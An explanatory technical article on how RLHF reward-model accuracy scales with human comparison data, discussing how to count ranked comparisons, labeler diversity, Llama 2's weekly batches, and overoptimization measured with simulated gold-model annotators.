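The choice of unit greatly affects where InstructGPT falls on another study's curve. Going from 33,207 to 1.2 million takes 5.2 doublings. OpenAI's summarization study found a gain of 1.1 points per doubling, so the two counts give predicted accuracies 5.7 points apart.

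The slope of a curve depends less on the unit. If every prompt has the same number of ranked responses, doubling the prompts also doubles the pairs, so the gain per doubling is the same for prompts and pairs. The gains differ if a developer adds responses to existing prompts. Going from four responses per prompt to eight doubles the responses but increases the pairs per prompt from 6 to 28, which is 2.2 doublings. The same improvement is then less than half as large per doubling of pairs as per doubling of responses.

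### Why the pairs overlap

The pairs from one ranking are not independent evidence. If a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, comparing A with C adds no information. In a ranking of nine responses, the eight pairs of adjacent responses determine all 36 pairs. One mistake can also affect several pairs. A labeler who misreads the worst of nine responses and ranks it first gets eight comparisons wrong.

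Nine responses can be ordered in 9! = 362,880 ways, so a ranking of them carries at most log₂(362,880), or about 18.5 bits, of information. Thirty-six independent comparisons could carry up to 36 bits.

| Responses ranked | Pairs | Most information in the ranking (bits) | Bits per response read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 15 | 9.5 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 18.5 | 2.1 |

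By this measure, InstructGPT's 33,207 rankings carried at most 150,000 to 610,000 bits. The real amount was lower, since a ranking reaches the limit only if every order was equally likely beforehand. OpenAI used rankings to speed up data collection, and the last column shows why they are attractive. A labeler who ranks nine responses to one prompt can provide about four times as much information per response read as one who judges separate pairs.

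When the InstructGPT team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the overlap between pairs caused the reward model to overfit, or memorize its training data, in a single pass. Each response appears in K − 1 pairs, so the model could train on the same response up to eight times in that pass.

The team fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses. The model now scores each response once and uses that score in all of its pairs. For example, the response ranked fifth of nine wins four pairs and loses four. If all nine start with equal scores, the four upward and four downward adjustments cancel out, leaving no net adjustment to that response's score. With shuffled pairs, the same response could cause eight separate updates in conflicting directions. Grouping also saved computation and greatly improved validation accuracy. Each training step covered 64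 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs, so the whole dataset took only about 520 steps.

Averaging also gives each prompt the same weight in InstructGPT's loss, whether the prompt has 6 pairs or 36, so in that sense the unit of data is the prompt rather than the comparison.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares InstructGPT's method of splitting each ranking into pairs with fitting the whole ranking at once. The second method uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two responses. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the labeler picks the best response, then the best of those remaining, and so on. A ranking of nine is therefore eight choices instead of 36 pairs. Both methods approach the correct scores as the number of rankings grows, but fitting the whole ranking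 gives less variable estimates. The paper's bound on the pair method's error shrinks with the square root of the number of rankings. The proof assumes that the reward is a linear function of fixed features and that people choose exactly as the model predicts, neither of which holds for a real reward model.

Newer datasets have the same counting problem. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model fine-tuned on 150,000 human-labeled examples, each a ranking of three responses. Each ranking contains three pairwise comparisons, so the dataset can be counted as 150,000 examples or 450,000 comparisons, a difference of 1.6 doublings.

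### More labels or more labelers

Comparisons can also overlap because the same people made them. About 40 contractors labeled InstructGPT's data. To check whether the reward model had learned their particular tastes, the team split the labelers into five groups and held out each group in turn, training reward models on the other four with three random seeds. Accuracy was 72.4% (± 0.4) on labelers from the training groups and 69.6% (± 0.9) on held-out labelers.

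Both figures come from the same reward models, so the amount of training data can't explain the 2.8-point gap. An unusually difficult group can't explain it either, because every group was used for training in some runs and held out in another. It is unclear whether the 72.4% includes comparisons that the models had trained on. If it does, some of the gap comes from memorization rather than differences between people.

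At 1.1 points per doubling, a gain of 2.8 points would take almost six times as much data. This comparison is rough because the rate comes from a different dataset, but it suggests that who provides the labels can matter as much as having many more of them. More labels from the same 40 people would teach the model more about those people's preferences, including ones that others don't share.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give a mathematical version of this argument. They bound the gap between a model's loss on its training comparisons and its loss across the whole population of users. With m raters who each label n comparisons, the bound depends on

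W/(mn) + B/m

where W is the average variance of the loss within one rater's comparisons, and B is the variance of the average loss between raters. The first term shrinks as the total number of labels grows. The second shrinks only with more raters, so some error remains even if each rater labels forever. For a fixed number of labels, the bound is lowest when every label comes from a different person.

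InstructGPT used 33,207 rankings from 40 labelers, or about 830 each. Even if B were only 1% of W, the second term, which covers differences between raters, would be about eight times as large as the first. The bound is a worst case for the loss and doesn't predict accuracy, but it indicates that a developer in this position would benefit more from new labelers than from more rankings by the existing ones.

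Barreto and colleagues tested the idea with simulated raters, each of whom liked or disliked 13 features of a response, such as its length. A reward model that could adapt to individual users predicted the preferences of 500 new users better when more raters had labeled its training data. Real raters probably differ in less regular ways than these simulated ones.

The labeler gap may also matter less for the finished assistant than for the reward model. A separate group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's about as often as the original labelers did. Adding labelers also takes extra effort, because OpenAI screened and trained its contractors before using their work.

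### More prompts or more responses per prompt

A developer with a fixed number of labels has to decide how to spread them across prompts. Ranking many responses to a few prompts trains the reward model on finer distinctions between answers, at the expense of the wider range of requests that more prompts would cover.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested this choice on mathematics in *Does RLHF Scale?*, using 11,000 questions. In one series of training sets, they used all the questions with 5, 10, 20 or 40 solutions each. In the other, they kept 40 solutions per question and increased the number of questions from one eighth of the set to all of it. Both series run from about 55,000 labeled solutions to 440,000, but the smallest training set has 11,000 questions in the first series and fewer than 1,400 in the second.

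Hou and colleagues evaluated each reward model by having it choose the best of 4 or 64 solutions to new problems. More questions and more solutions both helped, but at equal dataset size, the reward models trained on more questions consistently did better, by a larger margin when choosing from 64 solutions. They recommend collecting diverse prompts first and sampling multiple responses second.

This is good evidence for mathematics, but the labels recorded whether a solution was correct rather than which of two responses a person preferred. Correctness is the same standard for every question, but the standard for a good answer to an open-ended request may vary by prompt. New prompts could therefore be even more valuable for human comparisons, though this experiment can't confirm that. The test also measured the quality of the chosen solution rather than accuracy on pairs.

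*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) similarly concluded that, for reward models that grade each step of a solution, the diversity of problems mattered more than the number of step labels. It compared PRM800K, a dataset of labeled solution steps, with 100,000 examples from a more varied collection of problems. But an AI model labeled the more varied data, so the two datasets also differed in who judged the steps.

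*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, describes an experiment much closer to InstructGPT's counting problem. The team started with UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts, and formed more pairs from the same responses to make datasets of 180,000 and 383,000 pairs. Four responses make six pairs, so the larger dataset has almost exactly as many pairs as are possible. On average, models trained on 383,000 pairs performed about the same as models trained on 64,000, and scores on three benchmarks fell slightly. But adding new prompts noticeably improved results on several measures.

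Six times as many pairs therefore brought no overall benefit. If the pairs had been independent, 2.6 doublings at 1.1 points each would have added almost 3 points of reward-model accuracy. This evidence is indirect, because the team measured the policy's benchmark scores, not reward-model accuracy. They used direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Repeated responses may also have caused overfitting, as they did when OpenAI shuffled InstructGPT's pairs. If so, the extra pairs might have helped a little with better batching.

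### A result in favor of more responses

Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, came to the opposite conclusion. They started with Anthropic's conversations, which have two responses per prompt, and added two more from other language models. A reward model ranked all the responses. They then trained policies on datasets with the same total number of responses, and a different reward model scored the results. These are the scores for LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, with 48,000 responses in every dataset:

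| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Pairs | Score, training on the full ranking | Score, training on the top response only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 2 | 24,000 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| 16,000 | 3 | 48,000 | 55.9 | 55.5 |
| 12,000 | 4 | 72,000 | 57.5 | 56.1 |

Fewer prompts with more responses gave the best policy by both methods. But the datasets are equal only in the number of responses. The one with four responses per prompt has three times as many pairs as the one with two, so an experiment that fixed the number of comparisons might have produced a different result.

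The last column suggests another explanation, because training on the top response alone still gained 1.5 points, compared with 2.3 for the full ranking. The best of four responses is usually better than the best of two, so a policy that imitates it will improve even if it learns nothing from the comparisons. A reward model doesn't benefit this way because it learns to score responses, not write them. The study is therefore weaker evidence about reward models than about policies. The LLaMA results also come from a single random seed.

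### When an extra response is worth a new prompt

Theory suggests that the answer depends on how well the model can generalize from one prompt to another. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) analyzed datasets with several rated responses to each prompt. In one of their settings, the error bound for a model that learns from differences between responses has two parts. One shrinks only as the number of prompts grows, and the other shrinks as the total number of responses grows.

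Suppose the two parts have equal constants, and a developer has 10,000 prompts with two responses each. Doubling the responses per prompt reduces the bound by 17%, while doubling the prompts halves it. But if the true reward is instead a linear function of known features, the main part of the error depends only on the total number of responses. Another response to an existing prompt is then as useful as a response to a new one, provided there are enough prompts to begin with. The analysis uses numerical ratings, and the researchers leave open whether the same trade-offs apply to Bradley–Terry comparisons.

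Extra responses also have to differ from the existing ones. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) used a large reward model in place of human annotators to compare responses to the same prompt and to different prompts. The reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons did better, especially when the responses to each prompt were very similar. A simulated annotator can easily compare a poem with an answer about taxes, but people may find it hard to make such judgments consistently.

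The best balance may be different for test data. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) kept the number of test comparisons fixed and varied the number of responses per prompt. With more responses per prompt, test accuracy better predicted how well the reward model would pick the best of several answers, although the benefit faded quickly. Test accuracy did not become significantly better at predicting the results of reinforcement learning.

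The best number of responses per prompt also depends on how much work each new prompt takes. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a rule for dividing a computing budget between new prompts and more responses to old ones. If sampling from a new prompt takes no more computing than sampling again from an old one, the rule strongly favors new prompts. If processing a prompt takes a lot of computing, the best number of responses per prompt grows with the two-thirds power of the ratio between the computing needed to process a prompt and to generate a response, so a ratio eight times as high justifies four times as many responses. Human labelers face a similar trade-off, because they have to read a prompt before judging responses to it. Ranking nine answers to a long document may therefore be a sensible use of a labeler's time, even though the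 36 resulting pairs are far less useful than 36 comparisons on separate prompts.

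## Llama 2 and the claim that accuracy had not plateaued

Meta mostly avoided InstructGPT's counting problem when it built Llama 2-Chat, its 2023 chat assistant, because its labelers compared only two responses to each prompt. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) reports that Meta collected 1,418,091 of these comparisons, more than 15 times as many as Anthropic used to fit its equation, and concludes that reward-model accuracy "has not yet plateaued". Meta was probably right to expect its next batch of comparisons to help. But the comparisons changed as they accumulated, so the result is weaker evidence that increasing their number alone would have helped.

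### Fourteen weekly batches

Each labeler wrote a prompt, chose the better of two responses, and rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. The two responses came from different versions of the chat model, sampled with varying randomness, which made them less alike. Meta used pairs rather than longer rankings mainly to cover a wider variety of prompts.

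Labelers judged helpfulness and safety in separate tasks, since detailed instructions for making a bomb could help the person asking and still be unsafe. Meta also trained a separate reward model for each, because Anthropic's results had suggested that a single model might not perform well on both.

Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches:

| Batch | Comparisons | Running total | Average response length (tokens) |
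|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 5,561 | 159 |
| 2 | 17,072 | 22,633 | 171 |
| 3 | 30,146 | 52,779 | 196 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 88,985 | 183 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 138,360 | 163 |
| 6 | 57,746 | 196,106 | 198 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 280,494 | 210 |
| 8 | 95,235 | 375,729 | 212 |
| 9 | 127,235 | 502,964 | 215 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 639,693 | 230 |
| 11 | 136,868 | 776,561 | 251 |
| 12 | 181,293 | 957,854 | 251 |
| 13 | 210,881 | 1,168,735 | 256 |
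| 14 | 249,356 | 1,418,091 | 259 |

The running total of comparisons doubled almost exactly eight times between the first batch and the last, compared with three times in OpenAI's summarization experiment. Most of the eight doublings came early. The second batch alone accounts for two, while the last four batches, which contain 55% of all the comparisons, account for only 1.15.

These totals combine helpfulness and safety comparisons, so it is unclear how many of Meta's comparisons were used to train each reward model. Meta also used about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets, more than a million of them from the question-and-answer network StackExchange. Shen and colleagues cite Llama 2 as evidence that accuracy keeps improving with 2.9 million examples, but that figure includes the public data. Meta's accuracy curve covers only its own weekly batches, which total 1.4 million comparisons.

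### A curve without numbers

Touvron and colleagues trained reward models of several sizes on the growing collection of comparisons. Larger models were more accurate with a similar amount of data, and accuracy was still rising when all the data had been used. They published this result only as a graph, without a table of accuracies, a fitted equation or a gain per doubling. In the caption, they are a little more cautious than in the main text, writing that more data "generally" improves accuracy and that the models appear not to have saturated.

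Other results in the paper put a rough upper limit on the average gain per doubling of comparisons. Meta's final helpfulness model was 63.2% accurate on Meta's helpfulness test. The best public reward model Meta tried, from the Open Assistant project, scored 53.8% on the same test without being trained on Meta's comparisons. If a model trained on Meta's first batch would have done at least that well, accuracy rose by at most 9.4 points over eight doublings, or about 1.2 points per doubling. This limit is close to the 1.1 points in OpenAI's summarization experiment and the 1.04 points in the likelier reading of Anthropic's equation, but the true average for Llama 2 could be well below it.

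An average over eight doublings is also weak evidence about whether accuracy plateaued in the last one or two. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing, or roughly 14,000 in all. If half of them concerned helpfulness, the standard error of a 63% accuracy would be about 0.6 points. At 1.1 points per doubling, the last four batches would add about 1.3 points, which a test of this size could probably detect. The final batch alone would add only 0.3 points, too little to detect, so the test would have missed a plateau that began in the last week or two of collection.

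Meta's claim that accuracy had not yet plateaued is also modest, because it fits the power-law curve in the earlier example as well as a straight line. On that curve, the eighth doubling still adds 38% as much as the first.

### Clear preferences and close calls

Average accuracy also hides large differences between easy and hard comparisons. The table gives each final reward model's accuracy on its own test set, divided by how strongly the labeler preferred the chosen response:

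| Labeler's rating of the chosen response | Helpfulness model (%) | Safety model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7 | 94.3 |
| Better | 67.5 | 76.3 |
| Slightly better | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| All comparisons | 63.2 | 64.5 |

Both models are barely better than guessing on pairs where the labeler had almost no preference. People also agree less often on these pairs, so a model may have little to learn from them.

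The safety model is more accurate in every row, by as much as 13.6 points, but it leads by only 1.3 points overall because its test contains more close calls. If the safety test had the same mix of ratings as the helpfulness test, the safety model would lead by at least 4.8 points.

Improvements on clear cases can also be hard to see in the average. "Significantly better" pairs make up at most a third of the helpfulness model's test, because with a larger share its overall accuracy would be higher than 63.2%, whatever the mix of the other ratings. A 3-point gain on those pairs alone would therefore raise the average by at most 1 point.

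One of Meta's experiments shows this happening. The team changed the loss so that the reward model had to separate the scores further when the labeler's preference was strong:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

The margin m depends on the rating, and Meta tried two sets of values. In the larger set, m is 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". In the smaller set, the values are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The scores of the two summaries in the earlier example differ by 0.8. If the labeler chose the higher-scoring summary, the loss is 0.37 without a margin. With a margin of 1, the loss rises to 0.80, the same as if that summary scored 0.2 below the other, so training pushes the scores further apart.

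The larger margins raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, while accuracy on "negligibly better" pairs fell from 54.5% to 54.3%. Average accuracy rose only 0.4 points, from 62.5% to 62.9%. The smaller margins averaged 63.0%, but a difference of 0.1 points is well within the noise. Compared with the smaller margins, the larger ones did slightly better on clear cases and slightly worse on close ones.

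For the safety data, labelers also recorded whether each response was safe. In 18% of the comparisons, the preferred response was safe and the other was not, and the safety model was 94.3% accurate on these. It was 56.9% accurate on the 47% where both responses were safe, and 59.9% accurate on the 35% where both were unsafe. A perfect score on the first group would raise overall accuracy by only about 1 point.

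Meta trained the safety model with an additional objective for recognizing unsafe responses, which raised the share it caught at a fixed score threshold from 73.0% to 90.4%. Its overall accuracy rose by 0.8 points, less than the typical gain from doubling the data in the other studies. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model. If they are right, a reward model could become more useful to a developer even while its average accuracy stays flat.

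The same helpfulness model scored 63.2% on Meta's own test, 72.0% on Anthropic's and 80.0% on a set of Reddit preferences from Stanford. This 17-point range is strong evidence that accuracies measured on different tests aren't comparable. *ChatGLM-RLHF* nevertheless argues that its own reward model's accuracy, about 65%, is comparable to Llama 2's, even though the two companies used different internal tests.

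### What else changed from batch to batch

Meta's experiment did not isolate the effect of more comparisons, because at least four other things changed as well. The chat models that wrote the responses improved, and the responses grew about 60% longer. Meta asked labelers to start with fairly simple prompts and move on to harder ones. It also kept adding labelers, which may matter because reward models in OpenAI's InstructGPT experiment were less accurate at predicting the judgments of labelers they had not been trained on.

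As the chat models improved, labelers found it harder to choose between their responses. The share of "negligibly better" ratings rose sharply over the 14 batches, and the share of "significantly better" ratings fell. This could distort the accuracy curve in either direction, depending on how Meta tested the reward models.

If a developer tests each reward model on the newest batch of comparisons, harder pairs can make accuracy stall or fall, as in Anthropic's data, which looks like a plateau. If all four ratings were equally common, the helpfulness model's average accuracy would be 66.0%. If the shares shifted to a hypothetical 10% "significantly better", 20% "better", 30% "slightly better" and 40% "negligibly better", the same model's average would drop to 61.7%. At 1.1 points per doubling, a developer would need about 14 times as many comparisons to make up for that drop.

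A fixed test avoids this problem but can create the opposite one. Meta's main test combines equal numbers of held-out comparisons from each of the 14 batches. If the team used it for the curve, a reward model trained on the first few batches had to judge responses from chat models that did not exist when labelers made its training comparisons. In that case, each new batch helped both by adding comparisons and by making the training data more like the test.

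The second benefit could produce a rising curve by itself. Suppose a reward model is 65% accurate on the batches it has trained on and 61% accurate on the rest, however many comparisons it was trained on. Its average accuracy on the full test would be 63.9% after 10 batches and 65% after 14. That gain of 1.1 points from 1.15 doublings of the data is about the same rate as in the summarization experiment. A developer could easily mistake it for the effect of having more comparisons, although another million from the same chat models would add nothing.

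The 4-point gap in this example is assumed, but it is not extreme. In the comparison of summary datasets discussed earlier, a reward model trained on comparisons from a different source scored almost 5 points lower. The gap between successive versions of one chat model is probably smaller.

On the other hand, Meta's curve could understate what the same number of clear comparisons would have added. Late comparisons were more often close calls, with less reliable labels, so each one probably improved the reward model less than an early one did. The paper gives no way to tell which of the two effects was larger.

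A simple experiment, which Touvron and colleagues do not report, could have separated the effect of more comparisons from the effect of changes in the mix of chat models, prompts and labelers. Meta could have trained one reward model on a random half of the finished collection and another on all of it, then tested both on the same comparisons. The two training sets would have had the same mix, so the difference in accuracy would have measured the effect of doubling the number of comparisons.

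### Why Meta needed fresh comparisons

Meta was also running a production process and deliberately changed the data as it went. Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade when the chat model's responses change, so before each new round of training they collected comparisons of responses from the latest versions of the chat model.

This degradation happens partly because a reward model learns whatever distinguished good responses from bad ones in its training data. For example, if an early chat model often ignored half of a two-part question, the reward model could do well by favoring responses that covered both parts. Once the chat model always covers both parts, this preference no longer helps, and the remaining differences between responses may be ones the reward model has rarely seen. Training the chat model on the reward model's scores worsens the degradation,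 because it steers the chat model toward responses that score highly, including those that do so by mistake.

According to lecture slides from Stanford's course CS329H, developers generally train a reward model to distinguish between responses from their own language model, which makes it worse at judging responses from other models, such as GPT-4.

Fresh comparisons can be valuable even when the total hardly grows, as Bai and colleagues found at Anthropic. Llama 2's accuracy curve combined the effects of quantity and freshness, but it was still useful to Meta, which wanted to know whether to pay for another weekly batch. The curve is less useful to a developer who has a fixed chat model and wants to know whether to label twice as many of its responses.

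Older comparisons still had some value. In each of six rounds of post-training for Llama 3, its next generation of models, Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons available at that point. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains that Meta trained the policy mainly on the most recent batches, using direct preference optimization, so that the comparisons matched the policy's current responses.

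### What developers have disclosed since

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) breaks down Meta's later comparisons by type (82% general English, 7% coding, 6% reasoning and tools, and 5% multilingual) but doesn't give the total number. It also describes reward-model training but doesn't include a new curve showing how accuracy changes with more comparisons.

For Llama 3, Meta also changed how it handled pairs that labelers rated as close, training only on those rated "significantly better" or "better." The number of comparisons collected is therefore higher than the number used to train the reward model. Labelers also edited some of the preferred responses to improve them, which produced rankings of three responses and again raised the problem of how to count such rankings.

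Meta also dropped the margin from the loss, citing "diminishing improvements after data scaling". This most likely means that the margin helped less as the dataset grew, so the phrase is not evidence that accuracy had plateaued.

Other large developers have disclosed even less. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed documents published up to September 2025 on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. OpenAI mentioned collecting additional comparisons for GPT-4 without saying how many. Anthropic published about 160,000 comparisons from its early assistant and later mentioned adding some non-English feedback, without giving an amount. Chalkidis found no counts for Google's Gemini and Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, and only a general statement about combining human and synthetic data for Llama 4.

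Llama 2's 1.4 million is the largest count of human comparisons in Chalkidis's survey. Larger datasets exist, such as the 26 million pairs behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), but language models helped judge those. None of the later documents in the survey gives a total for newly collected human comparisons, so outsiders cannot tell how far beyond 1.4 million the largest developers have gone, or whether accuracy kept rising with the extra comparisons.

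## Experiments with simulated annotators

Meta could not tell how much of Llama 2's progress came from the number of comparisons, because its labelers, prompts and chat models all changed during the project. Researchers can hold everything but the number of comparisons fixed by replacing the labelers with a large reward model, usually one trained on human preferences, and treating its scores as the truth. This gold reward model labels pairs of responses, and the researchers train smaller reward models, called proxies, on its labels.

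Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this method at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* because human labels were too expensive for their experiment. They wanted to measure small effects, and fitting a curve takes many measurements. A gold model needs only some computing time to produce another 100,000 labels. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since used simulated choices to study how to reduce the number of comparisons developers need.

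With a gold model, researchers can also measure the quality of the responses a proxy selects, which matters more to a developer than accuracy on held-out pairs. The largest of these experiments used a gold model to score more than a million responses for testing alone, while Meta's labelers made 1.4 million comparisons in the whole Llama 2 project.

### What a gold model leaves out

In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, a policy answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a small proxy picked the best of several answers. Out of 10 answers, the proxy picked "A sponge". Out of 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes. The proxy scored that sentence higher than "A sponge", but the gold model scored it much lower (−0.34 against 0.48). This is an example of overoptimization, in which a wider search turns up more responses that the proxy overrates. Without the gold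 model, the researchers would have needed people to notice the mistake.

Out of 30,000 answers, the proxy picked one about potholes that let in water and damage passing vehicles. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge answer. Most people would probably prefer the sponge answer, but in the experiment the pothole answer counts as better.

Gao and colleagues consider this gap between the labels and what people want the main limitation of their method. In the version published in 2023, they add that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and probably underestimates it more as the proxy approaches the gold model's size. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, only twice as many as their largest proxy.

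Even a recent gold model can often disagree with human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a gold model with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories labeled by readers' votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Some of the disagreement must come from noise in the votes and some from the gold model's mistakes, which proxies trained on its labels learn as if they were correct.

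The study also gives a reason not to treat accuracy and reward as interchangeable. Proxies that reasoned in writing before giving a verdict were more accurate on held-out pairs than proxies that answered at once. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the proxy that answered at once reached a higher peak rating from the gold model. A limited check with a different judge was inconclusive, so this result may depend on the choice of gold model.

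### A threshold near 2,000 comparisons

Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons and held out 10,000 for testing. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on different amounts of the rest. The exact dataset sizes appear only on graphs, but the smallest were below 2,000 comparisons.

Proxies of every size learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, all of them improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Large proxies did not need much less data than small ones to reach this threshold, although some of OpenAI's other internal results contradicted this.

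One possible explanation is that a small dataset simply gives the model too few training steps. To test this, the team trained some proxies four times over on the same 2,000 comparisons and others once on 8,000 different ones, so that both took the same number of steps. For comparison, guessing gives a loss of 0.693. These are the averages across proxy sizes:

| Training data | Loss on held-out comparisons | Improvement on guessing |
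|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, once | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four times | 0.684 | 0.009 |
| 8,000 comparisons, once | 0.655 | 0.038 |

Repeating the data barely improved the loss. Using four times as many distinct comparisons improved it more than five times as much as repetition did, so the proxy reward models were limited by the number of comparisons rather than the number of training steps.

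The human experiments can neither confirm nor rule out such a threshold, because OpenAI's summarization curve begins at 8,000 comparisons and Meta's first weekly batch already had 5,561.

Gao and colleagues also looked for a formula that would predict the gold reward. When the proxy picks the best of N responses, they found that

gold reward = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected responses are from what the policy would ordinarily produce. For the best of N responses, the divergence is usually calculated as ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0 for a single response, about 1.4 for the best of 10 and about 8 for the best of 8,192. The coefficient α sets how quickly the reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly overoptimization reduces it. The maximum reward is α²/(4β).

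Both coefficients changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy's parameter count. More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues describe the trends with the amount of data as less clean than those with model size. The threshold may be part of the reason, since a logarithmic curve can't stay flat up to 2,000 comparisons and then start to rise.

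These labels had no noise, because they always favored the response that the gold model scored higher. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models and switched 25% of the labels at random to imitate human disagreement. Two annotators who each made such errors independently would agree 62.5% of the time, within the 60% to 75% range that Coste and colleagues cite for people.

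More data still helped with these noisy labels, but so did combining several proxies trained on the same data. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on identical comparisons, changing only the random seeds, and combined their scores. With noisy labels, this raised the gold reward from best-of-N selection by up to about 75% over the average single proxy. Without noise, the improvement was about 30%.

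### From 600 to 300,000 comparisons

Gao and colleagues had not found a formula for the effect of data, but Aouad and colleagues supplied one in September 2026. Their gold model is a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are Qwen models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Because the gold model and the proxies come from different families, they are less likely to share flaws.

The team took 1,000 prompts from Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, and sampled 600 responses to each from one fixed policy. They paired these responses to get 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in total. They trained each proxy in a single pass at a constant learning rate, as Anthropic had done with human comparisons, and evaluated it after different amounts of data.

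To test a proxy, the researchers sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The proxy picked the best of N responses, for N up to 8,192, and the gold model scored its picks. The outcome was the highest average gold reward at any N, measured as the gain over a randomly chosen response. This is a best case because the researchers used the gold model to find the N that gave the highest reward, before overoptimization set in. A developer would have to find that N with human judgments.

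The design also ties the number of comparisons to the number of prompts. The smallest training set has 600 comparisons but only two prompts, and the proxy processes all 600 in a single weight update. Human datasets usually have far fewer comparisons per prompt. Since new prompts tend to help more than extra responses to old ones, 300,000 comparisons on separate prompts might well have produced better proxies.

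### Why the reward should grow so slowly

Aouad and colleagues derived their law from a simplified model before testing it. With M for the number of comparisons and K for the permitted KL divergence from the starting policy, the achievable gain grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two quantities limits the gain. More comparisons don't help if the policy has to stay close to its starting point. If there are few comparisons, moving further doesn't help either, and in practice leads to overoptimization.

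In the model, the gold rewards of a large collection of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Only a fraction p of the responses are relevant to any prompt. The starting policy selects among these independently of their rewards, so its average reward is μ.

The first half of the proof bounds how much a policy can gain from M comparisons. These involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others earns only μ on average. Even given the exact rewards of all the compared responses, a policy could do no better than pick the best relevant one.

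Let Z be the amount by which that best response exceeds μ, or zero if none does. For any positive number t, e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(reward − μ)) over the relevant compared responses, because either Z is zero or one of the terms in the sum is e^(tZ) itself. For a bell curve, each term averages e^(t²σ²/2), so

average of e^(tZ) ≤ (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2)

By Jensen's inequality, e raised to the average of tZ is no larger than the average of e^(tZ). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

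average of Z ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln(1 + 2pM))/σ, which gives a limit of

σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM))

The limit is 3.7 standard deviations above average with 1,000 relevant responses and 5.3 with a million. Having a thousand times as many responses raises the limit by only about 40% because extremely good responses are so rare under a bell curve.

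The second half of the proof uses K to limit the gain. To get a reward above μ, a policy has to favor some responses over others, which moves it away from the starting policy. A standard inequality from information theory limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, and the smallest value of this expression is σ√(2K). Both limits always apply, so the gain can't exceed the lower one.

Aouad and colleagues also constructed a case that comes within a factor of about √2 of the limit when M and K are large. It uses all M comparisons to compare every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses, which reveals their full order.

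The law also implies that the amount of optimization, K, should grow with the logarithm of M, so each doubling of the comparisons justifies about 0.69 more divergence. For best-of-N selection, that means choosing from about twice as many responses.

In the simplified model, a response that nobody has compared looks average, whereas developers train real reward models to score new responses. None of the 128 test prompts appeared in the training data, so every gain in the experiment came from generalizing to new prompts. The theory represents this generalization only through p, the overlap between prompts. The gold rewards in the experiment also didn't follow a bell curve closely. The proof therefore gives a reason to try the formula, but the evidence that it applies to real reward models has to come from the experiment.

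### What the square root changes

Under the square-root law, each doubling of the data adds slightly less than the one before. Going from 600 comparisons to 1,200 raises √(ln M) by 0.134, while going from 300,000 to 600,000 raises it by 0.096, about 28% less. On a log-linear curve like Anthropic's, the two gains would be equal.

The table compares these two curves with the power law from the earlier examples:

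| Curve | Gain from doubling 300,000 comparisons, relative to doubling 600 | Comparisons needed to repeat the whole gain from 600 to 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | 100% | 150 million |
| Square root of the logarithm | 72% | 1.2 billion |
| Power law with exponent −0.2 | 29% | Impossible at any number |

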